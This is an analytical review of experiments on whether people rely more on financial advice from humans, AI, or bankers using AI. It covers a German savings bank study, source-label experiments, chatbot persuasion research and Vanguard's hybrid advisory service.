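Yang and colleagues emphasise that online participants expected bankers alone to be less than 70% accurate. At the bank, customers followed advice from a banker at least as often when they didn't know about the AI. If they shared the online participants' view of bankers, expected accuracy should have made them follow that advice less. This is the best evidence in the two experiments against a purely rational explanation. But it depends on comparing different people. The bank's customers were older and had come to a branch in person, so they may have had a higher opinion of bankers. They had also read the assurance about the banker's commission.

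The estimate for a banker using an AI supports the opposite conclusion. Participants expected this adviser to be right 7.25 percentage points more often than the AI alone. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, whatever the correlation between the two ratings, and is about as large as the effect on reliance. The gap would explain the whole effect if each extra point of expected accuracy led people to follow one more recommendation in a hundred. There is no evidence that people respond at that rate, but a modest difference in expectations could matter.

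The researchers have two replies. The first is that they told both groups the advice was about 70% accurate, which should have made expectations equal. It may have, but they did not ask participants again what accuracy they expected. Someone who expected 76% and then read "about 70%" might have settled on a number in between.

Their other reply is that adjusting for participants' expectations barely changes the banker's effect, which is 6.6 points without the adjustment and 7.1 with it. But the adjustment could hardly have made much difference, because everyone rated every kind of adviser before random assignment, so the two groups should have held the same expectations on average. Both groups expected a banker with an AI to do better than an AI alone, but only one group got the banker, and adjusting for shared expectations cannot remove the effect of that difference. A better test would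 be whether the banker's effect was larger among participants who expected a larger gap in accuracy between the two advisers.

### How the mediation analysis works

After their final decisions, participants rated their adviser. The rational trust items covered, for example, whether the adviser was like a real expert at predicting defaults, and the emotional trust items covered whether participants felt comfortable and content about relying on the adviser. Participants also answered questions about disappointment with the adviser's accuracy, autonomy and responsibility.

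The table shows how involving a banker affected each measure, with standard errors in brackets. The middle column gives the effect on a participant with average uncertainty. The last column gives the interaction, which is the difference between the banker's effect on someone who was unsure of all ten first decisions and on someone who was unsure of none.

| Measure | Effect of a banker at average uncertainty | Change in that effect from unsure of none to unsure of all ten |
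|---|---|---|
| Rational trust | 0.339 (0.200) | 1.192 (1.130) |
| Emotional trust | 0.305 (0.246) | 3.554 (1.385) |
| Disappointment with accuracy | 0.164 (0.399) | −0.355 (2.250) |
| Autonomy | −0.185 (0.403) | 3.955 (2.272) |
| Shared responsibility | 0.136 (0.092) | 0.490 (0.518) |

The interaction between the banker's involvement and participants' uncertainty was statistically significant only for emotional trust. For each additional decision, out of ten, that a participant was unsure about, the banker's effect on emotional trust grew by about 0.36 points on the rating scale. Unsure participants tended to report less emotional trust than confident ones in the AI-only group, and more in the hybrid group.

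Yang and colleagues then used moderated mediation to connect emotional trust with reliance. A mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable. Here, a banker might raise emotional trust, which might lead people to follow the advice. The indirect effect is the product of the strengths of these two links. The mediation is "moderated" when the strength of a link depends on another variable, in this case how unsure the participant was.

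Each extra point of emotional trust went with a rise of 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points, in the rate of following advice. The indirect effect is therefore approximately

(0.305 + 3.554 × *u*) × 0.041,

where *u* is how far the participant's share of unsure decisions lies above the average. The researchers compared people one standard deviation above and below the average, which their results imply is about 0.19, or two decisions in ten. For the more unsure person, the banker raises emotional trust by about 0.98 points and reliance by 4.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.6). For the more confident person, the indirect effect is −1.5 points (interval −4.2 to 1.2), which is indistinguishable from zero.

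At average uncertainty, the formula gives an indirect effect of only about 1.3 points. A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer, since adding emotional trust to the main regression reduced the banker's effect from 7.1 points to 5.9. If emotional trust explains the drop, about five-sixths of the average effect remains unexplained. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that emotional trust was the primary cause. Emotional trust may have mattered more among unsure participants, but even there the indirect effect of 4.0 points is well under half of the 10.6-point effect in the more unsure half of the sample.

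### Is the effect emotional and not rational?

The researchers randomly assigned the adviser but not emotional trust, so the experiment supports the claim that a banker changed how some participants felt, but not that those feelings changed their decisions. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so those who followed the adviser may have justified their decision by saying they felt comfortable. They may also have both followed the adviser and felt comfortable because they thought the advice was accurate.

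The wording of the questions adds to this problem. One item for emotional trust reads "I feel comfortable about relying on the human/AI advisor". In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults whether they would feel comfortable following some financial advice, and used the answer to measure intended reliance. The two studies use similar questions to measure a cause of reliance and reliance itself, so it would be surprising if emotional trust and intended reliance were not correlated. In Kapadia and colleagues' data, participants' other ratings helped to explain 83% of the variation in intended reliance, whereas the source label, the style of the advice and the type of decision explained at most 15%. Because participants gave all the ratings together, Kapadia and colleagues describe these links as associations, not causes.

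Rational trust was also harder to detect because Yang and colleagues measured it less reliably. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how closely answers to a scale's questions are related, was 0.78 for emotional trust but only 0.41 for rational trust. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The team dropped one item from each scale, partly because an independent German speaker found the wording ambiguous. The remaining two items correlated at 0.72 for emotional trust and 0.50 for rational trust. The item dropped from rational trust was about whether the adviser's estimates were unbiased, so the remaining items cover expertise but not honesty. A banker who seems more honest than an AI could therefore increase rational trust without affecting this measure.

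Even so, a banker's average effect on rational trust (0.339) was slightly larger than on emotional trust (0.305). Neither effect was statistically significant, and there is no sign in these results that a banker affects emotional trust more than rational trust.

The case for emotional trust therefore depends on the interaction with uncertainty. Its p-value is about 0.01, but the researchers tested five interactions. Multiplying by five, a strict correction for multiple tests, gives about 0.05. The interaction for rational trust was smaller, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The interaction for autonomy was slightly larger than the one for emotional trust, with a wider margin of error. The autonomy question is difficult to interpret because it asked participants to compare following an AI with following a human, whichever adviser they had.

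An effect that depends on uncertainty need not be emotional, either. Suppose a customer is 72% sure that a loan will default, and an adviser recommends it. If the customer's and adviser's errors are independent and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the customer should invest only if the adviser is right more than 72% of the time. Someone who held the participants' average expectations would reject the AI's recommendation (69%) and follow the banker who used an AI (76.25%). A customer who was 95% sure would ignore both advisers. So a purely rational banker effect could also be larger among people with some doubt than among those with almost none. (It would disappear again among people with no idea at all, who should follow either adviser.)

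Kapadia and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the rational trust explanation. They varied the source label separately from the style of the advice. Compared with no label, labeling the source as a certified financial planner raised participants' ratings of its knowledge by 0.225 standard deviations, but did not clearly reduce their concern that the advice was harmful or misleading. An AI label had no clear effect on either. The decisions were hypothetical and the planner did not use AI, so the result may not carry over to hybrid advice. Still, it gives some reason to think that a professional label changes people's beliefs about competence as well as their feelings.

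Overall, the online experiment is consistent with emotional trust being part of the explanation, mainly for people who are unsure. It does not rule out a role for rational trust, or show that emotional trust plays a larger role.

### Shared responsibility

Participants also said whether they, the adviser or both were responsible for their decision. Only 15 of the 87 gave the adviser any responsibility. Involving a banker increased that share by an estimated 13.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly −4 to 32), so shared responsibility could explain some of the extra reliance.

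Shared responsibility probably doesn't account for the whole 7.1-point increase in recommendations followed. If an extra 13.6% of participants shared responsibility with the banker, each of them would have had to follow about 52 more recommendations per hundred to raise the average by that much. Responsibility might matter more at a real bank, where customers can complain to a banker they know.

People may also hold a banker responsible for the advice and themselves responsible for acting on it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assisted a human adviser. The adviser's performance mainly affected trust in the adviser, and trust did not shift towards the AI even when it visibly caught and corrected the adviser's errors. The researchers infer that people still saw the human as responsible, but they base this only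 on ratings of trust. The experiment also concerned how people divide responsibility between an adviser and an AI, not between an adviser and themselves.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A more decisive experiment would randomise the proposed cause itself. The table suggests one change for each explanation.

| Explanation | What to vary | Expected result if the explanation is right |
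|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | The track record participants see for each adviser | The banker's advantage disappears when participants believe the records are equal |
| Emotional trust | A warm or neutral note from the banker, with the same facts | The warm note increases reliance without changing expected accuracy |
| Shared responsibility | Whether the banker must answer for bad advice | The banker's effect is larger when the banker must answer for it |
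| Giving up autonomy | Whether participants can hand over the decision entirely | More participants hand it over to a banker than to an AI |
| Social pressure | Whether the banker will see the participant's decision | The banker's effect is larger when the banker will see it |

Some of these changes would affect more than one cause. A banker who is held accountable for bad advice has a reason to be careful, so participants may also expect better advice. Researchers would therefore need to ask participants in every group how accurate they expect the advice to be, after they have read about their adviser.

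Psychologists usually vary the quality of the arguments to find out whether people are using a cue or thinking about the advice. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, explain that people who think carefully respond differently to strong and weak arguments. This test was impossible with the savings bank's advice, which contained a recommendation and a risk rating but no reasons. A follow-up could add good reasons to some recommendations and poor ones to others. If the banker is only a cue, naming one should increase agreement with both kinds of recommendation. A banker might also make people think less, since studies reviewed by Petty and Briñol found that people examine messages less carefully when they clearly trust the source. In that case, naming a banker would make the quality of the reasons matter less, and customers would become worse at rejecting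 bad advice.

When customers learn the banker's name might matter too. In experiments that Petty and Briñol describe, participants read a strong or weak message about a new painkiller and then learned that it came from either a federal agency or a 14-year-old's class report. The agency made the strong message more persuasive but the weak one less persuasive, because people became more confident in their existing objections to it. The effect on confidence appeared only when people learned the source after reading the message. A bank that named the banker after giving its reasons might therefore help customers reject bad advice, if they could spot its flaws.

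### When a comforting cue is a reasonable guide

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, reject the division into two routes and argue that people draw conclusions from cues and arguments alike, treating both as evidence. Someone who concludes that a loan is good because an expert recommends it and experts are usually right is making an inference, just like someone who reasons from the borrower's income. On this view, relying on a banker is reasonable if bankers' involvement is associated with better advice, even if the customer gives it little thought.

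Research that treats persuasion as a matter of probability supports this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes a study by Hahn and colleagues in which claims about a fictitious energy drink came from either a promotional email or an independent consumer watchdog. The effects of the source and the content roughly multiplied each other. One would expect this of sensible people, since a good argument is worth more from someone who is likely to have checked the facts.

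At the savings bank, the hybrid advice was no more accurate than the AI's, so a banker's involvement did not indicate better advice. It could indicate better advice at a bank where reviewers catch more of the AI's errors.

Feeling more secure can also be reasonable if someone is accountable for the advice, because that person has a reason to check it. The bankers in the field experiment had a small incentive to do so, since the researchers drew two recommendations at random and paid them €10 for each correct one. Comfort may also be useful in itself if it helps a nervous saver accept a risk worth taking. But it is a poor sign of accountability, since people can also come to feel comfortable with a chatbot.

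Accountability can also reduce what a customer loses by following bad advice. If a €100 loan either earns €10 or loses everything, the advice must be right about 91% of the time for the customer to break even. If the bank refunded half of any loss caused by wrong advice, that figure would fall to about 83%. A customer who only feels that the banker shares the risk, at a bank that refunds nothing, still needs the advice to be right about 91% of the time to break even.

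## Experiments that change only the named source of the advice

The savings bank's customers may have trusted their own bank's staff, so naming a human adviser might have less effect elsewhere. Researchers can test this cheaply by showing everyone the same text and changing only the source named above it. Any average difference in their responses comes from the named source.

### One forecast from three sources

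Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, varied only the named source of a stock market forecast. In late August 2024, they used Prolific to recruit 1,800 Americans who had invested in shares or exchange-traded funds. Participants estimated the return over the next 12 months of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, then read a forecast of 5% and gave a second estimate. One group read that the forecast came from Goldman Sachs analysts, another that it came from Goldman Sachs analysts using advanced AI tools, and the third that it came from an advanced AI model trained on financial data. The five participants whose estimates came closest to the actual return would each receive €50.

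The main measure is how much of the distance to the forecast people covered. Someone who starts at 9% and moves to 7% has covered half of it. The researchers call this share the learning rate and estimate it with a regression:

change in estimate = constant + learning rate × (forecast − first estimate).

The learning rate was 52.4% for the analysts, 46.8% for the analysts using AI and 49.7% for AI alone. The 5.6-point drop when analysts used AI has a p-value of 0.037, or between 0.055 and 0.070 after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The 2.7-point drop for AI alone could easily be due to chance. Both differences are small in practice. For someone who first expected a 10% return, learning that the analysts had used AI would reduce the move towards 5% by about 0.3 percentage points.

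Participants also rated the forecast's credibility from 1 to 7. AI alone scored 0.26 points below the analysts, a clear difference, and analysts using AI scored 0.14 below, which is less certain (p = 0.085). The University of Auckland's press release *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* reports that investors believe analysts most, then analysts with AI, then AI. This order matches the credibility ratings but not the changes in participants' own estimates, which were smallest when analysts had used AI.

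Stradi and Verdickt attribute the weaker response to lower credibility, but participants rated AI alone as less credible than analysts using AI, and it was no less influential. Another of their measures, expected return divided by a rating of the index's risk, fits their explanation better. On this measure, mentioning AI made a clear difference in both cases, and the difference was larger when AI was the only named source. However, the measure mixes beliefs about return with beliefs about risk.

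A bank deciding whether to put an adviser beside its AI can usefully compare the two groups that read about AI. Credibility was about 0.12 points higher and the learning rate about three points lower in the group told that analysts used the AI, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. This experiment therefore does not show the advantage that the banker had in Germany. The result is more striking because the AI-only version also left out the name Goldman Sachs. People moved no further towards the forecast even when it came with both human expertise and a famous bank's name.

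### Gender, politics and AI literacy

The averages don't show the large differences between groups of participants. The table gives learning rates calculated from the published regressions. AI literacy is the number of correct answers to five questions about everyday uses of AI.

| Participants | Analysts | Analysts using AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 44.5% | 41.7% | 36.5% |
| Women | 60.8% | 54.0% | 66.3% |
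| Democrats | 54.4% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Everyone else | 51.7% | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| Three AI questions right | 61.7% | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| All five right | 44.1% | 45.1% | 43.0% |

Women moved further than men towards every forecast, and furthest towards the one from AI alone. In the press release, Verdickt suggests that men are more sceptical of AI because they tend to be overconfident about their financial abilities. Overconfidence would explain why men gave all three sources less weight than women did, but not why they gave AI the least.

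Participants who answered all five AI literacy questions correctly moved less towards every forecast than those who answered three correctly, although the paper describes AI-literate investors as more responsive to AI forecasts. The drop was largest for the analysts' forecasts. Participants who knew more about AI gave the analysts no extra weight and treated the three sources almost alike.

With this many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. When Stradi and Verdickt tested gender, politics and AI literacy together, the difference by AI literacy was the most robust. The political difference in how people responded to advice from AI alone halved, and could then have been due to chance.

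### Other names for the AI

People might distrust "an advanced AI model" because they have never used one, so Stradi and Verdickt named ChatGPT as the AI in a second experiment with 600 new participants. The learning rate was 9.6 points lower for ChatGPT alone (p = 0.092) and 5.9 points lower for analysts using it (p = 0.271) than for analysts who used no AI. ChatGPT's credibility was 0.36 points lower than the analysts'. The difference between the two experiments could easily be due to chance, though the researchers suggest that investors may distrust ChatGPT even more than a generic AI model.

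Averaging both experiments, with more weight on the larger one, gives a loss of about six points for analysts using AI and four for AI alone. Those figures are too close to rank. Mentioning AI seems to reduce a forecast's influence slightly, and naming a human alongside the AI does not clearly restore it.

Another 600 people read the forecast without a named source and learned afterwards who had made it. Credibility was again lower for AI alone than for the analysts, by 0.29 points. Participants gave their estimates before learning the source, so this experiment measured what they thought of the source and not how much they relied on it.

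A Canadian trial found a tendency in the opposite direction. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), produced with Ontario's securities regulator, participants received a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai. They then divided an imaginary $20,000 between shares, fixed income and cash. People advised by Alex with the AI tool stayed closest to the suggestion. Their allocations deviated from it by 8.9% less (about $404 less) than those of people advised by Alex alone, and people advised by Kai fell in between. The trial had 7,771 participants over two waves, but the differences did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance, which they had made stricter because they were comparing several groups.

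### Results that favour AI

Some researchers find that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, a tendency called algorithm appreciation. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants whose pay depended on their decisions. They received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants consistently followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

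The recommendations came from different sources, so the two groups probably read different text. Participants may have followed ChatGPT more because its advice was better, clearer or closer to what they already wanted to do. Merkle's study therefore better reflects the use of a real AI adviser than Stradi and Verdickt's, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of naming a source. Merkle thinks people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Merkle also found that the preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when participants could watch how their investments were doing, perhaps because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations.

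In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Zaino argues that people will let a well-designed AI challenge their financial beliefs, though they would often resist the same challenge from a human adviser. The claim draws on experiments that Ross, So and Lo (2026) report in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, but none of those experiments included a human adviser.

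Ross and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100. In their first study, participants talked to a chatbot about the misconception they held most strongly and about a neutral statement with no correct answer. Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with the neutral statement, and the change was still there ten days later.

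In the next study, a chatbot instructed to correct the misconception reduced agreement with it by 49 points compared with an unrelated task. A chatbot that only discussed the misconception had no average effect, but 27.6% of its participants moved at least five points further into their existing belief, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. Both chatbots were AI, so the difference came from their instructions. In a third study, participants changed their minds much less when the arguments were pitched well below their financial knowledge, and they thought the chatbot less competent.

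These experiments show that an AI can change financial beliefs a great deal. A human adviser who had the same conversation might have done better or worse.

Zaino also describes research by So, Sussman and Yang on what people are willing to tell an adviser. Participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI, but they were less willing to tell a financial adviser about frivolous spending than about a medical emergency. Zaino concludes that people open up more readily to an AI when the subject is embarrassing.

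The quality of financial advice depends partly on what customers disclose. A customer who hides credit card debt may get an unsuitable recommendation, whether it comes from a person or an AI. A bank that tells customers an employee will read their answers could therefore increase their reliance on the advice while making the advice worse, if they disclose less as a result.

### Style and label

A source's way of writing may matter more than its name. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the two separately in an experiment with 285 American adults, which also supplied the ratings in *Trustworthy FinAInce*. They wrote each piece of advice in three styles: neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant; structured and based on principles, like a certified financial planner; and informal, like a post on an online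 forum. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. Some participants saw the correct source label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

Participants rated planner-style advice above AI-style advice on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The difference in willingness to rely on the advice was 0.23. Without labels, participants still rated planner-style advice higher on eight measures, and correct labels added little. Wrong labels had a larger effect, and AI-style advice labeled as a planner's scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality than the same advice with no label.

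The researchers wrote the planner-style versions themselves, so the result is about a writing style that a chatbot could imitate. A firm could make its AI sound like a planner and gain some of a planner's appeal even if no one had reviewed the advice.

Differences between the styles were clearest when the advice was labeled as AI. When it was labeled as a planner's, the styles differed mostly in how readable people found them. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label may make people more watchful and an expert label more deferential. If so, a banker's name could make customers worse at catching bad advice as well as more likely to follow it. The evidence is thin, because the comparisons were descriptive and only 93 participants saw wrong labels. Every version also made the same recommendation, so the study did not test whether people notice when advice is wrong.

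### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. When Merkle let people choose an adviser, most picked the professional, but people who were given ChatGPT's advice followed it more than others followed the professional's. Stradi and Verdickt's participants rated AI alone as the least credible source but moved towards its forecast about as far as towards the analysts'. Surveys of whom people trust therefore probably exaggerate how much less they would follow an AI than a human. Both studies offered money for good answers, although only five of Stradi and Verdickt's 1,800 participants could win any.

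The type of task may also explain why a human made more difference at the savings bank than in the forecast experiment. Readers can combine a forecast with their own estimate, and nobody has to take responsibility for the result. A customer must either follow or reject a recommendation to lend €100, and a nervous one may want a person's backing for that decision. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require putting the same source names on a forecast and on a recommendation based on that forecast.

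Growing familiarity with AI does not explain the two experiments' different results well. Yang and colleagues' online experiment, which found that people relied more on a banker using AI than on AI alone, took place on the same platform as Stradi and Verdickt's and less than a month earlier. That gap is too short to explain the difference, but nationality, investing experience or the kind of advice might. The familiar name ChatGPT also did not help in the American study.

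Length of contact is a more plausible explanation. In the American experiments, a name in one line above the text changed the learning rate by a few points. Ross and colleagues' chatbot could answer objections and adapt its arguments, and its instructions made a difference of about 50 points in people's beliefs. The scales are not comparable, but the effect of a label is probably a poor guide to how a bank's customers will respond to an AI, or to a banker, after a real conversation.

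### Following a forecast that may be wrong

Experiments that keep the text constant cannot show whether reliance was appropriate. Everyone in Stradi and Verdickt's main experiment saw the same 5% forecast, whose wording came from a Goldman Sachs outlook published the previous November. The S&P 500 rose by about 15% in the year after the experiment. Participants had expected about 8% on average, so moving towards 5% took most of them further from the actual return, and their error grew least with the source they followed least. One year's return is a poor test of a forecast, but if the index had risen by 4%, the same responses would have looked like well-placed confidence in human analysts.

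Another of Stradi and Verdickt's experiments suggests that a name's influence can have little to do with quality. They gave 600 people the AI's forecast and told some of them which statistical method it used. With no method named, the learning rate was 38%. Naming ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a line to data, raised it to 57%, although the researchers note that this method does worst at forecasting returns. When the method was instead described as having the properties of a "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator", the rate was 37%. Ordinary least squares has those properties under textbook conditions, so participants were responding to how the method sounded.

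A human name could increase reliance on right advice, wrong advice or both. An experiment that uses the same advice text for everyone can measure at most one of these effects, so measuring both requires changing the advice too. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this by having advisers promote either the better or the worse of two index funds.

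## Vanguard's hybrid service: advisers who keep clients invested

Saving for retirement takes decades, and a good plan does little for someone who abandons it in the first bad year. An adviser might therefore help clients by keeping them from leaving at the wrong time, even without improving the recommendations. The best evidence for this comes from Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid service of the American investment firm Vanguard. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues tracked about 50,000 clients between 2014 and 2018 in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025). Some advisers kept noticeably more of their clients than others, although advisers had almost no influence on how the service invested the money.

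### An algorithm for the portfolio, a person for the client

New clients gave their age, income, preferences and investment horizon. A rule-based algorithm turned these answers into a financial plan and a portfolio, mostly of low-cost index funds. Before joining, clients had to meet an adviser, who explained the plan. The algorithm then managed the portfolio, while the adviser kept in touch and helped with matters such as taxes and debt. Once the researchers accounted for market returns and the client's age or share of stocks, the adviser's identity did almost nothing to explain a client's returns.

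According to Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, clients with more than $500,000 got their own adviser. Vanguard matched each client's free times with those of advisers who had room for more clients, without considering how good the advisers were at keeping clients, so the assignment was close to random. Clients of the more and less successful advisers had similar wealth, holdings and past returns. They differed slightly in age and gender, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

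Every client had an adviser, so the study compares advisers with each other and can't show what would have happened without one. For each client, the researchers calculated the share of the same adviser's other clients who stayed in the service. They left out the client's own decision because including it would have automatically linked that decision to the adviser's score. They classed advisers above the median as high-retention and the rest as low-retention.

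### Who left, and when

After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of those with low-retention advisers. The table shows the share of clients who quit in a given month, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Client's portfolio | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser | Reduction in quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not lose money last month | 0.447% | 0.345% | 23% |
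| Lost money last month | 0.584% | 0.353% | 40% |
| Average return since joining not negative | 0.442% | 0.335% | 24% |
| Average return since joining negative | 0.620% | 0.432% | 30% |

A bad month made clients of low-retention advisers more likely to quit, but had almost no effect on clients of high-retention advisers. In calm periods, clients of high-retention advisers were about 23% less likely to quit than clients of low-retention advisers. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, reported a reduction of 23% for all clients and 21% for experienced ones. The 2025 estimates imply that the reduction for experienced clients was also 23% in calm periods, and 49% after a bad month. The data include no crash on the scale of 2008, so it is unclear whether advisers could keep clients from quitting during one.

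Automated advice without an adviser may also lose influence when prices fall. *Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025) describes a French service that sent investors alerts and let them decide what to do. Investors became significantly less likely to follow the alerts in falling markets. But simulations suggested that full automation would have performed only marginally better over the whole period, so ignoring some alerts probably cost them little.

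At Vanguard, high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers. The difference came from meetings the advisers arranged themselves, mostly beyond the check-ins Vanguard required. In falling markets, however, low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients than high-retention advisers did. Greig and colleagues conclude that good advisers build clients' confidence before markets fall, while the others try to restore it too late. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the number of meetings, and advisers who arrange more of them may be better in other ways.

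Among clients who left, those with low-retention advisers more often said they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, while those with high-retention advisers more often mentioned cost or performance. Greig and colleagues see this as a sign that high-retention advisers explain the service better. However, these figures are shares of the clients who left. If an adviser persuades clients not to leave for one reason, the other reasons will make up a larger share of departures, even if no more people leave for them than before.

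### Discomfort, pessimism and uncertainty

The 2023 version of the study distinguishes three sources of algorithm aversion. Clients may dislike letting an algorithm manage their money (discomfort), expect it to earn too little (pessimism) or be unsure how much it will earn (uncertainty). An adviser could reduce all three.

In the 2025 model, clients decide each month whether to stay. Apart from some random variation, which covers reasons such as suddenly needing the money, a client quits if

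*m* + *u* + (1 − *ρ*) × *F* < 0.

Here *m* is the extra return the client expects from the service over the next month, compared with investing alone. *u* is what the client gains or loses from the service apart from investment returns, measured on the same scale. Discomfort lowers it, while peace of mind or help with taxes raises it. *F* is the expected value of being able to choose again next month, and (1 − *ρ*) is the chance that the client will still be investing then. *F* is never negative because the client can always leave. Someone who is unsure about the service may therefore stay through a bad period to see whether it improves.

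A pessimistic client starts with a low *m*, and an uncertain client's *m* falls more after a bad month. Greig and colleagues estimate that clients of high-retention advisers began as confident as if they had watched the service for about 20 years, compared with 12 years for other clients. If first-month returns were five percentage points lower than expected, clients of high-retention advisers would lower their expected monthly return by about 0.02 percentage points, and other clients by about 0.035.

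However, most of the estimated benefit comes from *u*. Giving clients of low-retention advisers only the extra confidence would be worth 0.4% of their wealth, while raising only *u* would be worth 8.9%. That fits the idea that advisers work mainly through emotional trust, which the savings bank researchers tried to measure with ratings in their online experiment. But *u* doesn't measure feelings directly. In the model, both groups start with the same accurate expectation of returns, so if high-retention advisers made their clients too optimistic, some of that optimism would show up as a higher *u*.

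The tenure results also raise a question about the confidence explanation. Initial confidence should matter less as clients see more of the service's actual returns, but the paper's tables show larger estimates of the advisers' effect for longer-standing clients, both in calm periods and after losses. The paper's introduction instead describes the effect as stronger among newer clients. The differences between the two groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the effect fades with tenure.

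### Trust and the nerve to invest

Reassurance could also make people richer. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) compares financial advice to medicine. Many people know too little about investing to take risks alone, so they leave their money in the bank. A trusted adviser makes them less anxious about risk, so they invest more. This trust comes from things like personal relationships and advertising, not from past performance.

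In their model, an investor puts the following share of wealth into a risky asset:

share invested = (*R* − *f*) / (*a* × variance),

where *R* is the expected return above that of a bank deposit, *f* is the adviser's fee and *a* is the investor's anxiety about taking risk with that adviser. Suppose shares are expected to earn five percentage points more than a deposit, with a variance of 0.04, and the adviser charges 1%. An investor with an *a* of 4 would put a quarter of their wealth into shares. If trust reduced *a* to 2, they would invest half, and expect to earn two points more on their total wealth than if they had left it all in the bank. They would do worse than the market because of the fee, but better than they would have done alone.

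Trust also lets the adviser charge more. Suppose the same investor would be about 56% more anxious with a rival adviser. In the model, they would pay the trusted adviser up to 1% even if the rival charged nothing. If they expected shares to earn ten percentage points more than a deposit, they would pay up to 2% and invest twice as much, which would quadruple the adviser's income.

It makes no difference to that income whether ten points is realistic, as long as the client believes it. An adviser who warns a client that a fashionable fund is overpriced gives up income, and one who offers the fund earns more. Gennaioli and colleagues therefore expect trusted advisers to pander to clients' beliefs instead of correcting them. (Shleifer and Vishny co-founded an investment firm, in which Vishny still had a stake when the paper appeared.)

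*Trust and Delegated Investing*, by Weber, Germann and Loos, offers some experimental support for the link between trust and risk. Participants played a game in which the amount players returned to others measured their trustworthiness. Participants then took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy money manager, even one who charged more.

The theory fits Vanguard's clients less well. They had already been investing on their own, typically for more than a decade, and held 56% of their portfolios in equities before joining and 59% afterwards. Few are likely to have needed an adviser to give them the confidence to invest at all. Greig and colleagues cite *Money Doctors* as one explanation for a higher *u*, which is a fixed benefit. Gennaioli and colleagues considered modelling trust this way but preferred to treat it as lower anxiety about risk. A fixed benefit would lead people to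 hire a trusted manager even for a risk-free investment, and would not explain why riskier products carry higher fees.

Vanguard's advisers also had little opportunity to pander to clients, because the algorithm chose the portfolio. An adviser who can promote a worse fund could use the same trust to harm clients. This is a reason to have advisers reassure clients and leave recommendations to the algorithm, provided that its recommendations are sound.

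### Whether staying is good for the client

Keeping clients invested helps them if the portfolio is good and the fee is fair. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) provides evidence on both from the same service. It covers 55,202 clients who joined between 2015 and 2017 and stayed for at least six months. After joining, clients held more index funds and foreign investments and much less cash. Their expected returns fell slightly but their risk fell by 15.8%, so their Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe investment divided by risk) rose by 16.1%. Rossi and Utkus call the results descriptive because clients chose to join, although the algorithm made the portfolio changes mechanically.

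Rossi and Utkus list lower fees among the benefits, which is true of the funds but not of the service as a whole. Average fund costs fell from 0.23% to 0.10% of assets a year, but Vanguard charged up to 0.30% for advice. A client charged the full rate therefore paid about 0.40% in total, which is $850 a year more than before on a $500,000 portfolio. That still seems reasonable for a better-diversified portfolio, financial planning and an estimated six hours saved a year. Other services can be much worse value. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, from King's Business School, reports on a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models, in which the advisers' fees erased much of their advantage.

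Staying with the service was therefore probably good for most clients, especially those who would have sold in a panic. But a client who could hold the same few index funds without an adviser could have saved the advisory fee by leaving. Clients who quit the service under low-retention advisers were 50% more likely than other quitters to stay at Vanguard and manage their own money. Greig and colleagues do not report how their investments performed afterwards, so it is hard to know what leaving cost them.

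The researchers estimate that replacing a low-retention adviser with a high-retention one is worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of their wealth, or $48,000 for someone with $500,000. They infer this from how often clients quit, assuming that people stay because they value the service.

By the paper's own conversion, the same method values access to the service with a low-retention adviser at 83% of a client's initial wealth, which is implausible. The estimate is so high because few clients leave and the model makes no separate allowance for inertia, so it treats clients who have lost interest but never get around to cancelling as if they were satisfied. The 9.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much clients benefit, although the difference in quit rates is good evidence that advisers affect whether clients stay.

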